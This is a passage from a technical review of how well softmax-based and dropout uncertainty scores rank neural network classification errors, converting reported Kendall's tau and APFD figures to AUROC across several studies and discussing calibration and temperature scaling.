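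AUROC ignores how accurate the network is, which Traub and colleagues count as a flaw. A network with 2% errors and an AUROC of 0.85 is far safer to deploy than one with 20% errors and an AUROC of 0.95, because undetected errors, averaged over all levels of coverage, make up 0.3% of the first network's inputs and 2.8% of the second's. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that if two models are equally accurate and one's receiver operating characteristic lies above the other's throughout, its risk-coverage curve is also better throughout. AUROC is therefore a fair way to compare several scores on one network, but comparing networks also requires their error rates.

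Some studies report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the examples ranked most uncertain are mostly errors. A random ranking scores about π, the network's error rate, so the baseline differs between networks. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* therefore reports a random detector's score beside each result.

### Where "moderate to strong" comes from

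The correlations of about 0.4 on real data and 0.6 on data with added adversarial images come from Ma and colleagues. The first version of their paper, from April 2019, covers two networks:

- a ten-layer version of the image network VGG16, which they trained on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks) and which reached an accuracy of 92.32%;
- a small network from the DeepXplore study, which they trained on Fashion-MNIST (70,000 pictures of clothes in ten classes) and which reached 92.88%.

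Each dataset has 10,000 test images. They rejected the MNIST digits because a network could easily reach 100% accuracy on them. For every test image, they recorded whether the prediction was right and computed six scores: the maximum probability, their three dropout scores and two versions of surprise adequacy.

They first sorted the images by each score and measured the network's accuracy on the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. With the four uncertainty scores, accuracy rose at every step, as it should if the errors are concentrated among the images ranked first. With the surprise scores, it dropped partway through. They then computed Kendall's tau, Pearson correlation and distance correlation. Distance correlation is zero only when two variables are independent, so it detects any kind of dependence, but it has no sign. The table also omits the signs of the other two, since some scores are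 high when the network is certain and others when it is uncertain.

| Score | CIFAR-10: tau | Distance | Pearson | Fashion-MNIST: tau | Distance | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL score (dropout votes) | 0.416 | 0.464 | 0.469 | 0.384 | 0.460 | 0.477 |
| Weighted variance | 0.374 | 0.476 | 0.480 | 0.318 | 0.459 | 0.461 |
| Maximum probability | 0.321 | 0.465 | 0.444 | 0.308 | 0.479 | 0.488 |
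| Variance | 0.302 | 0.461 | 0.463 | 0.285 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| Surprise, likelihood-based | 0.078 | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
| Surprise, distance-based | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.065 | 0.050 |

The "0.4" is a rounded summary of three different measures, and for the maximum probability the tau is closer to 0.3. The scores can't perfectly separate right predictions from wrong ones, as Ma and colleagues concluded, but this doesn't follow from the correlations being what they called moderate. Even a perfect score without ties would have a tau of only 0.377 at the error rate of their CIFAR-10 network.

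The second test also included adversarial images from three algorithms, added one algorithm at a time: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), DeepFool and a saliency-map attack (JSMA). The tau of the maximum probability rose to about 0.66 on CIFAR-10 with each algorithm, and the Pearson correlation rose from 0.44 to about 0.86.

### Converting the correlations to AUROC

Ma and colleagues did not report AUROC, so the values in the last column below are converted from their tau values using the relation above.

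| Test images | Error rate | Highest tau without ties | Reported tau of the maximum probability | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, real only | 7.7% | 0.377 | 0.3205 | 0.93 |
| with DeepFool images | 38.5% | 0.688 | 0.6587 | 0.98 |
| with FGSM images | 38.5% | 0.688 | 0.6639 | 0.98 |
| with JSMA images | 38.5% | 0.688 | 0.6637 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST, real only | 7.1% | 0.364 | 0.3077 | 0.92 |
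| with DeepFool images | 38.1% | 0.687 | 0.4340 | 0.82 |
| with FGSM images | 38.1% | 0.687 | 0.6695 | 0.99 |
| with JSMA images | 38.1% | 0.687 | 0.6701 | 0.99 |

On real CIFAR-10 images, a "moderate" tau of 0.32 corresponds to a ranking about 85% of the way from random to perfect. Its APFD would be 0.89, so the average error would be about 11% of the way down the ranking. Testers who interpret 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 would badly underrate the ranking.

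The conversion also shows that most of the rise in tau from 0.32 to 0.66 came from the higher error rate. If the AUROC had stayed at 0.93 while the error rate rose from 7.7% to 38.5%, tau would still have risen to 0.59, about four-fifths of the actual increase. Better ranking accounts for the rest. Pearson correlation also depends on the error rate. If the gap between the two group means and the spread within the groups had stayed the same, the added errors would have raised it from 0.44 to 0.67. The reported value is 0.86, so the added images were also easier to tell from correct predictions than ordinary errors are.

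The DeepFool images for Fashion-MNIST show most clearly how tau can mislead. Adding them raised tau from 0.31 to 0.43, suggesting a stronger association, but lowered the implied AUROC from 0.92 to 0.82 because errors on these images were harder to rank than errors on real images.

These conversions assume that the reported figures are tau-b. The paper doesn't state this, but tau-a can't exceed 2π(1 − π), which is 0.14 for the real CIFAR-10 images and at most 0.5 for any π, and the reported values are well above both limits. The conversions also assume that the accuracies quoted for the two networks apply to the 10,000 test images, and that each network misclassified every added image. If the network had classified a tenth of the CIFAR-10 DeepFool images correctly, the implied AUROC would be 0.99 instead of 0.98.

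The paper's text describes doubling the test set, which means adding 10,000 adversarial images, but the caption to the results gives 5,000. The table uses 5,000. With 10,000, the CIFAR-10 error rate would be 53.8% and the implied AUROC for DeepFool 0.97, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

The most important assumption is that few inputs have equal scores.

### Why the dropout votes exceed the cap

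On real CIFAR-10 images, the KL score has a tau of 0.4158, above the supposed maximum of 0.377. This is because every input with a unanimous dropout vote gets the same KL score, and tau-b leaves pairs with tied scores out of its denominator, which makes the result larger.

In the ten-input example, suppose the last six inputs all had the same score. All six are correct predictions, so the order within each pair of an error and a correct prediction stays the same, and the AUROC stays at 0.875. But 15 pairs now have equal scores, which shrinks tau's denominator to √(30 × 16) and raises tau from 0.447 to 0.548. Tau would reach 1 if the score had only two values, one for errors and the other for correct predictions.

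If a share t of all pairs have equal scores, the cap on tau becomes √(2π(1 − π)/(1 − t)). A tau of 0.4158 on CIFAR-10 therefore requires t to be at least 0.18, which would be the case if 42% of the images had unanimous votes. The real percentage of such images is probably much higher, since a network with 92% accuracy should give the same answer on most images even with a few neurons missing. If it were 80%, the KL score would have an AUROC of about 0.83, below that of the maximum probability, so its higher tau is no evidence that it ranks errors better. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for checking medical data, notes that tau-b accounts for ties, but here that adjustment raises the value.

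Ties can only lower the implied AUROC of the maximum probability, so the values in the table above are upper limits. If half of the real CIFAR-10 images had the same maximum probability, which can happen when a computer rounds very high probabilities to 1, the AUROC would be 0.87 instead of 0.93. The higher error rate and the smaller share of ties in the larger test set would then together explain about two-thirds of the rise in tau after the DeepFool images were added. The fall in AUROC for DeepFool on Fashion-MNIST would disappear only if about three-quarters of the real images had the same score.

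### Adversarial images on their own

A score may respond to the artificial noise in adversarial images and not to the errors themselves. A mixed test set can't distinguish the two effects, because the network misclassifies nearly every noisy image. To separate them, Ma and colleagues ran FGSM on 100 random test images from each dataset. For each one, they kept both the final image, which the network got wrong, and the image from one step earlier, which it still got right. Each dataset's 200 images all contain noise and exactly half are errors, so tau can be at most 0.71.

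The tau of the maximum probability fell to 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on Fashion-MNIST. These imply AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.52, the second hardly better than guessing. None of the dropout scores had a tau above 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 their taus were 0.59 to 0.65. The paper's statement that no score performed well on either dataset therefore doesn't match its results.

The control is hard because the two images in each pair lie just on either side of a class boundary. The maximum probability is low on both sides, and a score that measures closeness to the boundary should give the two images nearly the same value. The score could therefore still work on ordinary errors, but the result shows that a good deal of the 0.66 correlation on mixed data came from the difference between real and altered images. Ma and colleagues concluded that adversarial data are not a challenging test of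 such scores.

### What changed in the journal version

Ma and colleagues published the study in 2021 in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*. The authors' copy of the article covers eight combinations of network and dataset, including the MNIST digits, and five attack algorithms. It reports only Kendall's tau, on the grounds that testers care about the order of the inputs, not the score values. The main correlation for real data fell from about 0.4 to about 0.3, and the one for mixed data stayed at 0.6. The table gives the results for the maximum probability on real data, with the caps and AUROCs that follow from the reported accuracies.

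| Network and dataset | Error rate | Highest tau without ties | Reported tau | Implied AUROC (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.5% | 0.171 | 0.280 | none |
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.137 | 0.208 | none |
| WLeNet, MNIST | 0.4% | 0.093 | 0.099 | none |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 10.7% | 0.437 | 0.352 | 0.90 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 10.0% | 0.424 | 0.337 | 0.90 |
| WLeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 0.364 | 0.313 | 0.93 |
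| NetInNet, CIFAR-10 | 9.2% | 0.409 | 0.339 | 0.91 |
| VGG10, CIFAR-10 | 8.0% | 0.384 | 0.365 | 0.98 |

The correlations are lowest on MNIST, as the formula predicts, because the networks make the fewest errors there. They are therefore not evidence that the maximum probability works worst on the easiest dataset. All three MNIST values are above the cap, so the maximum probability must have had many ties. For the first network in the table, at least 79% of the test images would need to have the same score. Rounding in the computer could produce this, since these networks are extremely confident. The article discusses ties only for the variance and KL scores, and uses the maximum probability to break them. Its mixed-data results also imply ties, since some reach 0.78 and no score without ties can exceed 0.71 at any error rate.

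The article also reports that the main correlations on real data are statistically significant, with p-values below 0.00001. With thousands of images, even a weak association can reach this level. For example, on 10,000 images with 8% errors, a ranking with an AUROC of only 0.55 would have a p-value below 0.00001.

Ma and colleagues also changed their results for surprise adequacy. In the first version, the distance-based score had almost no correlation with errors, but in the journal version its tau ranges from 0.09 to 0.32, close to that of the variance score. The journal version uses Kim and colleagues' formula, while the first version divides by the new input's own distance to the nearest training example of another class. The first version's very large advantage for uncertainty over surprise is therefore unreliable, although the maximum probability still had the higher tau on all eight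 networks.

The journal version didn't reproduce the collapse on adversarial images alone. Ma and colleagues ran FGSM and a second attack, Carlini–Wagner, on 600 images and kept the images from every step instead of only the last two. The tau of the maximum probability was 0.66 to 0.71 with FGSM and 0.44 to 0.66 with Carlini–Wagner, which makes smaller changes to the images. The new test is easier because images from the early steps are still far from a class boundary. The article doesn't give the error rates of these sets, but since the cap on tau is never above 0.71, even a tau of 0.44 implies an AUROC of at least 0.81 if ties are few. The KL score, which had looked strongest on real data in the first version, had taus of only 0.06, 0.10 and 0.10 on three of the eight networks with Carlini–Wagner images.

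## Evidence on data like the training data, across datasets and architectures

Ma and colleagues tested small networks on three image datasets. Later studies added text, photographs in as many as 1,000 classes, and hundreds of architectures. Uncertainty scores should predict errors best on unshifted data (test inputs from the same source as the training data). Even there, their AUROC ranges from about 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the network and the dataset.

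### The DeepGini study and its replication

Feng and colleagues tested the Gini score with two networks on each of four image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They rescaled APFD so that the worst possible order scores 0 and the best scores 1. Since APFD lies between π/2 and 1 − π/2, the rescaled value equals the AUROC, by the relation in the last section. For LeNet-5, a small network trained on MNIST, the Gini ranking scored 0.984, and the best of the coverage and surprise methods scored 0.658. They did not compare Gini with entropy or the maximum probability, and they did no statistical analysis.

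Weiss and Tonella repeated the study in 2022 with code they wrote without consulting the original. They replaced SVHN with IMDb, a set of film reviews that a network classifies as positive or negative. Because chance affects training, they trained 100 networks for each dataset. They compared 39 methods: Gini, four other uncertainty scores, 24 coverage methods and 10 surprise methods. The table gives the average APFD of the uncertainty scores, in per cent, and the AUROC derived from Gini's APFD.

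| Dataset | Error rate | Gini | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy | Dropout | AUROC of Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9% | 98.22 | 98.22 | 98.21 | 98.20 | 97.35 | 0.986 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.9% | 86.35 | 86.42 | 86.28 | 86.03 | 83.71 | 0.903 |
| IMDb | 16.3% | 73.52 | 73.52 | 73.52 | 73.52 | 60.38 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.8% | 70.89 | 70.81 | 70.55 | 70.97 | not tested | 0.802 |

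The error rates come from the accuracies that Weiss and Tonella list for a retraining experiment. Those accuracies may have been measured on only part of the test data, so the third decimal of the AUROC is unreliable. The MNIST value is still close to the original 0.984.

The APFD is lowest on CIFAR-10, but the AUROC is lowest on IMDb. The CIFAR-10 networks get nearly a third of the images wrong, so even a perfect ranking would have an APFD of only 84.6%. On IMDb a perfect ranking would reach 91.9%, so the 73.5% there is the weaker result.

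The four softmax scores differ by at most 0.42 points on any dataset. Weiss and Tonella compared all 741 pairs of methods across the 100 networks, with a strict correction for the number of comparisons, and found no significant differences among the softmax scores. This correction can hide a small but consistent difference, but a gap of less than half a point would hardly matter to a tester.

The coverage methods did far worse, and sometimes worse than a random order. On IMDb, one version of neuron coverage scored 26.5%, so reversing its order would have scored 73.5%, as good as the uncertainty scores. But the same measure scored 48.6% on CIFAR-10, about the same as a random order, and a tester without labels cannot know whether to reverse the order.

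Sorting by distance-based surprise worked better, reaching 92.5% on MNIST, 76.7% on Fashion-MNIST, 66.2% on IMDb and 61.2% on CIFAR-10. These results are well above chance but below those of the softmax scores on every dataset.

### Why dropout gives conflicting results

Dropout takes the most computation of the uncertainty scores in the table, but it is the worst on all three datasets where Weiss and Tonella tried it, with an AUROC of only 0.62 on IMDb. Their dropout score was the share of 200 runs per input that disagreed with the most common answer. Like Ma and colleagues' KL score, it cannot rank inputs against each other when all runs agree.

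In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) ran ImageNet classifiers 30 times per image with dropout on and used the entropy of the result as the uncertainty score. Its AUROC was consistently lower than that of the maximum probability from a single run.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues averaged the probabilities from 50 runs and took the maximum of the average. With their convolutional networks, this lowered AURC (lower is better) on all six of their unshifted datasets.

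Differences in the measures used explain much of the disagreement. Averaging many runs can make the classifier more accurate, and AURC rewards higher accuracy as well as better ranking. But a more accurate averaged classifier does not help a tester who has to find the errors of one fixed network. For that purpose, the results of Weiss and Tonella and of Galil and colleagues are more relevant, and they favour the single run.

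### Six datasets with existing networks

A comparison from September 2026 by Li and colleagues covers larger and newer networks. They took trained classifiers from earlier studies and public repositories:

- ResNet-20, a convolutional network, for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10;
- VGG16, another convolutional network, for SVHN;
- DeiT, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another, for the 100 classes of ImageNet-100;
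- BERT, a language model that developers adapt to classification, for AG News (news stories on four topics) and DBPedia.

They compared their own method with 23 others. The table lists Gini's results on unshifted data, from highest to lowest APFD. The last two columns are calculated from the published APFD, the accuracy and the test set size.

| Dataset | Network | Error rate | Errors | APFD of Gini (%) | AUROC of Gini | Standard error of AUROC |
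|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | BERT | 1.0% | 679 | 90.7 | 0.911 | 0.008 |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 4.6% | 1,205 | 88.7 | 0.906 | 0.006 |
| ImageNet-100 | DeiT | 11.2% | 561 | 86.9 | 0.916 | 0.008 |
| AG News | BERT | 6.6% | 498 | 85.1 | 0.876 | 0.010 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-20 | 7.5% | 753 | 83.7 | 0.864 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 19.7% | 1,970 | 77.2 | 0.838 | 0.006 |

Converting to AUROC moves ImageNet-100 from third place to first, and shrinks the gap between the best and worst datasets from 13.5 points to 7.8. The standard errors show that the new order at the top is not meaningful either. They come from a common approximation for an AUROC of A measured on m errors:

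standard error ≈ √(A²(1 − A) / ((1 + A) × m))

The approximation assumes that the scores follow a convenient family of distributions and that correct predictions far outnumber errors. At an AUROC of 0.90, it gives standard errors of 0.021 for 100 errors, 0.007 for 1,000 and 0.002 for 10,000. Precision depends on the number of errors, so DBPedia's 70,000 test items give no more precise an estimate of the AUROC than 5,000 photographs do. The top three datasets are too close to separate, as are AG News and Fashion-MNIST, but CIFAR-10 is clearly the hardest of the six.

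The four softmax scores again gave nearly the same results, differing by less than 0.8 APFD points on every dataset. Entropy was the best of them on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AG News, and margin was the best on SVHN, ImageNet-100 and DBPedia. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment five times but did not retrain the networks. A softmax score always gives the same order for a fixed network, so the repetitions don't measure how much these results would change with retraining.

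Their comparison understates how well surprise can predict errors, because they converted the surprise values into a coverage measure before ranking, a step that Weiss and Tonella had found to be harmful. The distance-based version scored 49.3% on Fashion-MNIST, no better than a random order, while Weiss and Tonella got 76.7% on the same dataset by sorting on the surprise values directly. The two studies also used different networks, but the conversion probably explains most of the gap. A few methods that use the training data or the network's internals did beat the softmax scores on individual datasets, most clearly on DBPedia.

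### 523 ImageNet classifiers

One or two architectures per dataset are too few to show how much the architecture matters. Galil and colleagues computed the AUROC of the maximum probability for 523 public ImageNet classifiers and found a range of 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. For CIFAR-10 they give a range of 0.92 to 0.94. They also compared the networks with people, whose confidence in their own answers typically has an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.75 in psychological studies. The tasks are different, and they call the comparison somewhat unfair.

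Accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated across the ImageNet classifiers, with a rank correlation of 0.03. EfficientNet-V2-XL, one of the more accurate networks, had the lowest AUROC, and ViT-L/16-384, a vision transformer near the top for accuracy, had the highest. Within a family of similar networks the correlation can be strong, but its direction varies. AUROC rises as DLA networks get larger and more accurate, but falls in the XCiT family.

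Galil and colleagues found no negative correlation between AUROC and accuracy across their 523 networks, which they offer as evidence against a known objection that AUROC might favour bad classifiers. Suppose someone turns a network's least confident correct predictions into errors but leaves every confidence value alone. The network is now worse, but its AUROC is higher because the new errors were already near the top of the uncertainty ranking. Galil and colleagues reply that a real network's confidence would change along with its answers.

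The differences are large enough to matter in practice. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about, and 95% accuracy on the most confident 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% accuracy, however many of its most confident predictions were kept. Cattelan and Silva show that its error rate rises as the selection narrows to its most confident predictions. Testers who ranked this network's predictions from most to least uncertain would find many of its errors at the bottom of the list.

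Only some vision transformers did so well, and others with the same design but different training did not. Galil and colleagues compared the training settings of the two groups and found no clear explanation, though they ruled out the amount of data and the use of heavily altered training images as likely causes. Architecture alone is therefore a weak guide to how well a model's uncertainty scores will work.

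### What a later study of 84 classifiers adds

Cattelan and Silva confirmed the wide spread on 84 ImageNet classifiers, many of them from the same public collections. To test how much of it could be removed without retraining, they adjusted how each network's confidence score is calculated from its logits, using a few thousand labelled images kept apart from the test set. This noticeably improved the ranking for 58 of the networks. For the other 26, the plain maximum probability was already as good as anything they tried.

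After the adjustment, the networks differed much less in how well they ranked their errors, and the more accurate networks generally ranked them better. On the scale from Section 2, where 0 is a perfect order and 1 is chance, EfficientNet-V2-XL improved from 0.440 to 0.169, passing VGG16, which stayed at 0.184. Most of the spread that Galil and colleagues found therefore comes from a fault in how some networks distribute their probabilities, which a tester can correct with some labeled data.

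Among the digit networks of Byun and colleagues, the more accurate networks ranked their errors better. The 523 ImageNet classifiers show this trend only after their scores are adjusted, which suggests that accuracy does go with better ranking but that the distorted probabilities of some modern networks hide the relationship.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers on six datasets

Jaeger and colleagues trained convolutional networks and a vision transformer on the same six datasets. The convolutional networks were fairly small, and the vision transformer was pretrained on ImageNet before they fine-tuned it for each task. The datasets include iWildCam (camera-trap pictures of animals), CAMELYON (medical images) and BREEDS (ImageNet photographs regrouped into broader classes). The table gives each network's accuracy and the AUROC of its maximum probability on unshifted data.

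| Dataset | Convolutional: accuracy | AUROC | Transformer: accuracy | AUROC | Transformer's AUROC in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 76.0% | 0.875 | 62.1% | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| BREEDS | 90.7% | 0.922 | 97.9% | 0.944 | 0.889 |
| CAMELYON | 94.0% | 0.892 | 98.0% | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 0.873 | 91.6% | 0.903 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 0.937 | 98.8% | 0.949 | 0.859 |
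| SVHN | 96.1% | 0.929 | 97.3% | 0.881 | 0.836 |

The average AUROC is 0.905 for the convolutional networks and 0.908 for the transformer, so the scores rank errors about equally well for both designs overall. The transformer is more accurate on five of the six datasets. Jaeger and colleagues add that its errors may be harder to detect, since a network that makes few errors probably no longer makes the obvious ones. On single datasets, the AUROCs of the two designs differ by as much as 0.07 in either direction. On SVHN, the transformer is more accurate, but its scores rank errors clearly worse.

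The last column shows a loss caused by rounding rather than by what the network learned. 32-bit arithmetic rounds very high probabilities to exactly 1 (Section 2). On CIFAR-10 this happened to 82% of the transformer's predictions, and the resulting ties lowered its AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. Jaeger and colleagues discovered the problem when they stored logits in 16-bit format to save disk space, which lowered the AUROC to 0.693. They recommend converting logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax. The convolutional networks lost almost nothing in 32-bit arithmetic because they were less confident.

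Jaeger and colleagues also tested several more elaborate confidence scores, including three that change how the network is trained or add a component to it. On every dataset where the test data were like the training data, the maximum probability, from one run or averaged over dropout runs, was the best score or close to it.

### One dataset, five networks

Most of these studies use CIFAR-10, so it shows how much results can differ when only the network and its training change. The AUROCs are for the maximum probability.

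| Study | Network | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and Tonella | their own design, average of 100 | 69.2% | 0.80 |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-20 | 80.3% | 0.84 |
| Jaeger and colleagues | convolutional | 94.4% | 0.94 |
| *RAT* | convolutional | 97.6% | 0.90 |
| Jaeger and colleagues | vision transformer | 98.8% | 0.95 |

The fourth row describes the network in *RAT* (2025), a paper on training networks to detect their own errors, before that training. The AUROC rises with accuracy up to an accuracy of about 94%, but not above that, where the *RAT* network is more accurate than Jaeger and colleagues' convolutional network but has a lower AUROC. Rounding of the confidence scores may explain part of this, since a network with so few errors is usually very confident.

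On Fashion-MNIST, Weiss and Tonella's networks were less accurate than Li and colleagues' ResNet-20 (90.2% against 92.5%) but had a higher AUROC (0.90 against 0.86). The choice of network can therefore change the AUROC on one dataset as much as the choice of dataset does.

For the classifier that Gogulapati tested, maximum probability and entropy ranked the inputs almost identically, and both had an AUROC of about 0.92.

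### Language models without a fixed list of classes

The BERT classifiers choose from a fixed list of topics, so the four scores apply to them unchanged, and their AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.91 are within the range for images. A generative language model, the kind behind chatbots, instead writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but this is a poor measure of confidence because it tends to be lower for longer answers and is split among different wordings of the same answer. A 20-token answer in which every token had a probability of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.36. If a model would write "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" with 0.1, its most likely answer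 has a probability of 0.5, although the probability that it names Paris is at least 0.9.

Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities corrects for answer length. To correct for differences in wording, a tester can have the model answer the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing and compute the entropy of the shares of answers in each group. A tester can also ask the model how confident it is.

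Errors are also harder to define for free-form answers, because a person or another model has to judge whether an answer is right, and it may be only partly right. Li and colleagues note that their method can't be applied directly to generative systems, because there is no predicted class and a fault is no longer a misclassification. Multiple-choice questions have a fixed list of options, so the formulas work on the options' probabilities. None of the studies above tested open-ended answers, so their AUROCs and their finding that the choice of score hardly matters may not hold for chatbots.

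### How large a difference has to be

The difference between an AUROC of 0.77 and one of 0.88 is large in practice. Suppose an ImageNet classifier gets 10,000 of 50,000 images wrong, and a tester can label only the 10,000 images with the most uncertain scores. If the scores of errors and of correct predictions are both normally distributed with equal variance, the tester finds about 4,700 errors at an AUROC of 0.77 and about 6,300 at 0.88, compared with 2,000 from random selection. With this many errors, the standard error of the AUROC is under 0.004, which is too small to explain the spread across the 523 classifiers.

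By the same calculation, a difference of 0.01 in AUROC corresponds to about 150 of the 10,000 errors. In the studies by Weiss and Tonella and by Li and colleagues, switching between the four softmax scores changed the AUROC by less than 0.01. The exceptions are networks with very many classes and distorted probabilities, such as EfficientNet-V2-XL.

There is less evidence on how much the AUROC changes when the same network is trained again. Weiss and Tonella's table gives only averages. Jaeger and colleagues trained ten networks instead of five for CAMELYON because the results there varied so much. *RAT* reports an AUROC of 0.898 ± 0.012 on CIFAR-10. With about 245 errors among 10,000 test images, the formula above gives a standard error of 0.013, so a spread of this size is unsurprising. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between two networks, each trained once and tested on a few hundred errors,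 are therefore weak evidence that one architecture is better.

A tester can measure a particular network's AUROC directly by labelling randomly chosen inputs. If the error rate is about 20%, 500 labels give about 100 errors and a standard error in the AUROC of 0.02 to 0.03. This is enough to distinguish a network at 0.77 from one at 0.88, but not one at 0.88 from one at 0.90. At an error rate of 1%, finding 100 errors this way takes about 10,000 labels, which may exceed the tester's budget.

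## How calibration and training choices change the ranking of errors

Two networks with the same design can rank their errors very differently after different training. Developers often use training techniques that improve a network's calibration, the agreement between its confidence and its accuracy, but several of these techniques make the ranking of errors worse.

### Calibration and how to measure it

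A network's confidence in a prediction is its maximum probability. The network is calibrated if, for every confidence level, the predictions at that level are right that often, so that 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Two predictions rarely have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

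ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Galil and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. This example has 100 predictions and three bins:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 90% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
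| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 55% | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.055. It does not depend on which predictions within a bin are wrong, but the ranking of errors does. The AUROC is 0.85 if the errors in each bin are its least confident predictions and 0.56 if they are its most confident.

### A calibrated network can rank errors no better than chance

A network that is 90% confident in every prediction and right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because every input gets the same score and the ranking doesn't help a tester find errors. A network that is right 60% of the time, with 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong, has an ECE of about 0.37 but an AUROC of 1.

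Galil and colleagues make the same point with two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always 95% confident. Model B is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who acts only on the predictions that model B makes with 0.6 confidence never loses, although by the formula above model B's ECE is 0.40 and model A's is zero.

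A real network can also be overconfident and rank its errors well. Gogulapati's classifier was far more confident than accurate, with an ECE of at least 0.057, but its AUROC was 0.92.

This is consistent with the earlier result that accurate probabilities give the best possible order, because that result requires the probability to be right for each input. Calibration only requires it to be right on average over all inputs with the same confidence, so the network that is always 90% confident may be treating easy images and nearly impossible ones alike. Good calibration also limits what a ranking can achieve, since the most uncertain predictions of a calibrated two-class network are wrong only about half the time.

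### Temperature scaling

The most common way to calibrate a trained network is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers the confidence, and a temperature below 1 does the opposite. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains that the largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Developers usually choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the true labels on held-out data.

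Papers often state that temperature scaling leaves the ranking by maximum probability unchanged. A recent example is *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026). This is true for two classes, where the maximum probability is 1/(1 + exp(−gap/T)) and the gap is the difference between the two logits. At any temperature T, a larger gap gives a higher probability.

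With three classes it can fail:

| Input | Logits | Maximum probability at T = 1 | at T = 2 | Gap between the top two logits at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, −18) | 0.881 | 0.731 | 2 | 1 |
| B | (3, 0, 0) | 0.909 | 0.691 | 3 | 1.5 |

At temperature T = 1, input A is more uncertain than input B, so a tester labels it first. At T = 2, input B comes first. The maximum probability equals 1/(1 + R), where R is the sum of exp(−gap/T) over all the other classes and each gap is measured from the top logit. Input A has one strong rival class, which contributes 0.135 to R at T = 1 and 0.368 at T = 2. Input B has two weaker rivals, which together contribute 0.100 and then 0.446. Raising the temperature increases the contributions of weak rivals by a larger factor than those of strong ones, so the maximum probability falls more for an input with several weak rivals. Temperature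 scaling divides the gap between the top two logits by T for every input, so it never changes a ranking by this gap.

*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which the ranking of three images by confidence is different at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3. At very low temperatures, the ranking approaches the one given by the gap between the two largest logits. At very high temperatures, it depends on how far the largest logit lies above the average of all the logits, so even the least likely classes affect it.

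Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, accept that temperature scaling can swap the order of two inputs but expect very few swaps, because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak because a swap can last beyond the tie. Inputs A and B tie at a temperature of 1.44 and stay in the new order at every higher temperature. The number of swaps depends on how many pairs tie at a temperature between 1 and the chosen T, which varies from network to network.

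The experiments disagree, as one would then expect, on whether temperature scaling improves the ranking of errors. Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that it lowered the ECE but left the ranking about as far from perfect as before. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that it made the ranking slightly worse on their networks, and that even choosing T on the test set brought almost no gain. Galil and colleagues, however, found that temperature scaling raised the AUROC of most of the ImageNet classifiers they tried. Cattelan and Silva found both outcomes on ImageNet, using a scale from 0 (perfect order) to 1 (chance): VGG16 barely changed, from 0.184 to 0.185, while EfficientNet-V2-XL improved from 0.440 to 0.351. Large changes need many classes and a network that spreads noticeable probability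 over the unlikely ones.

### Calibration methods that create ties

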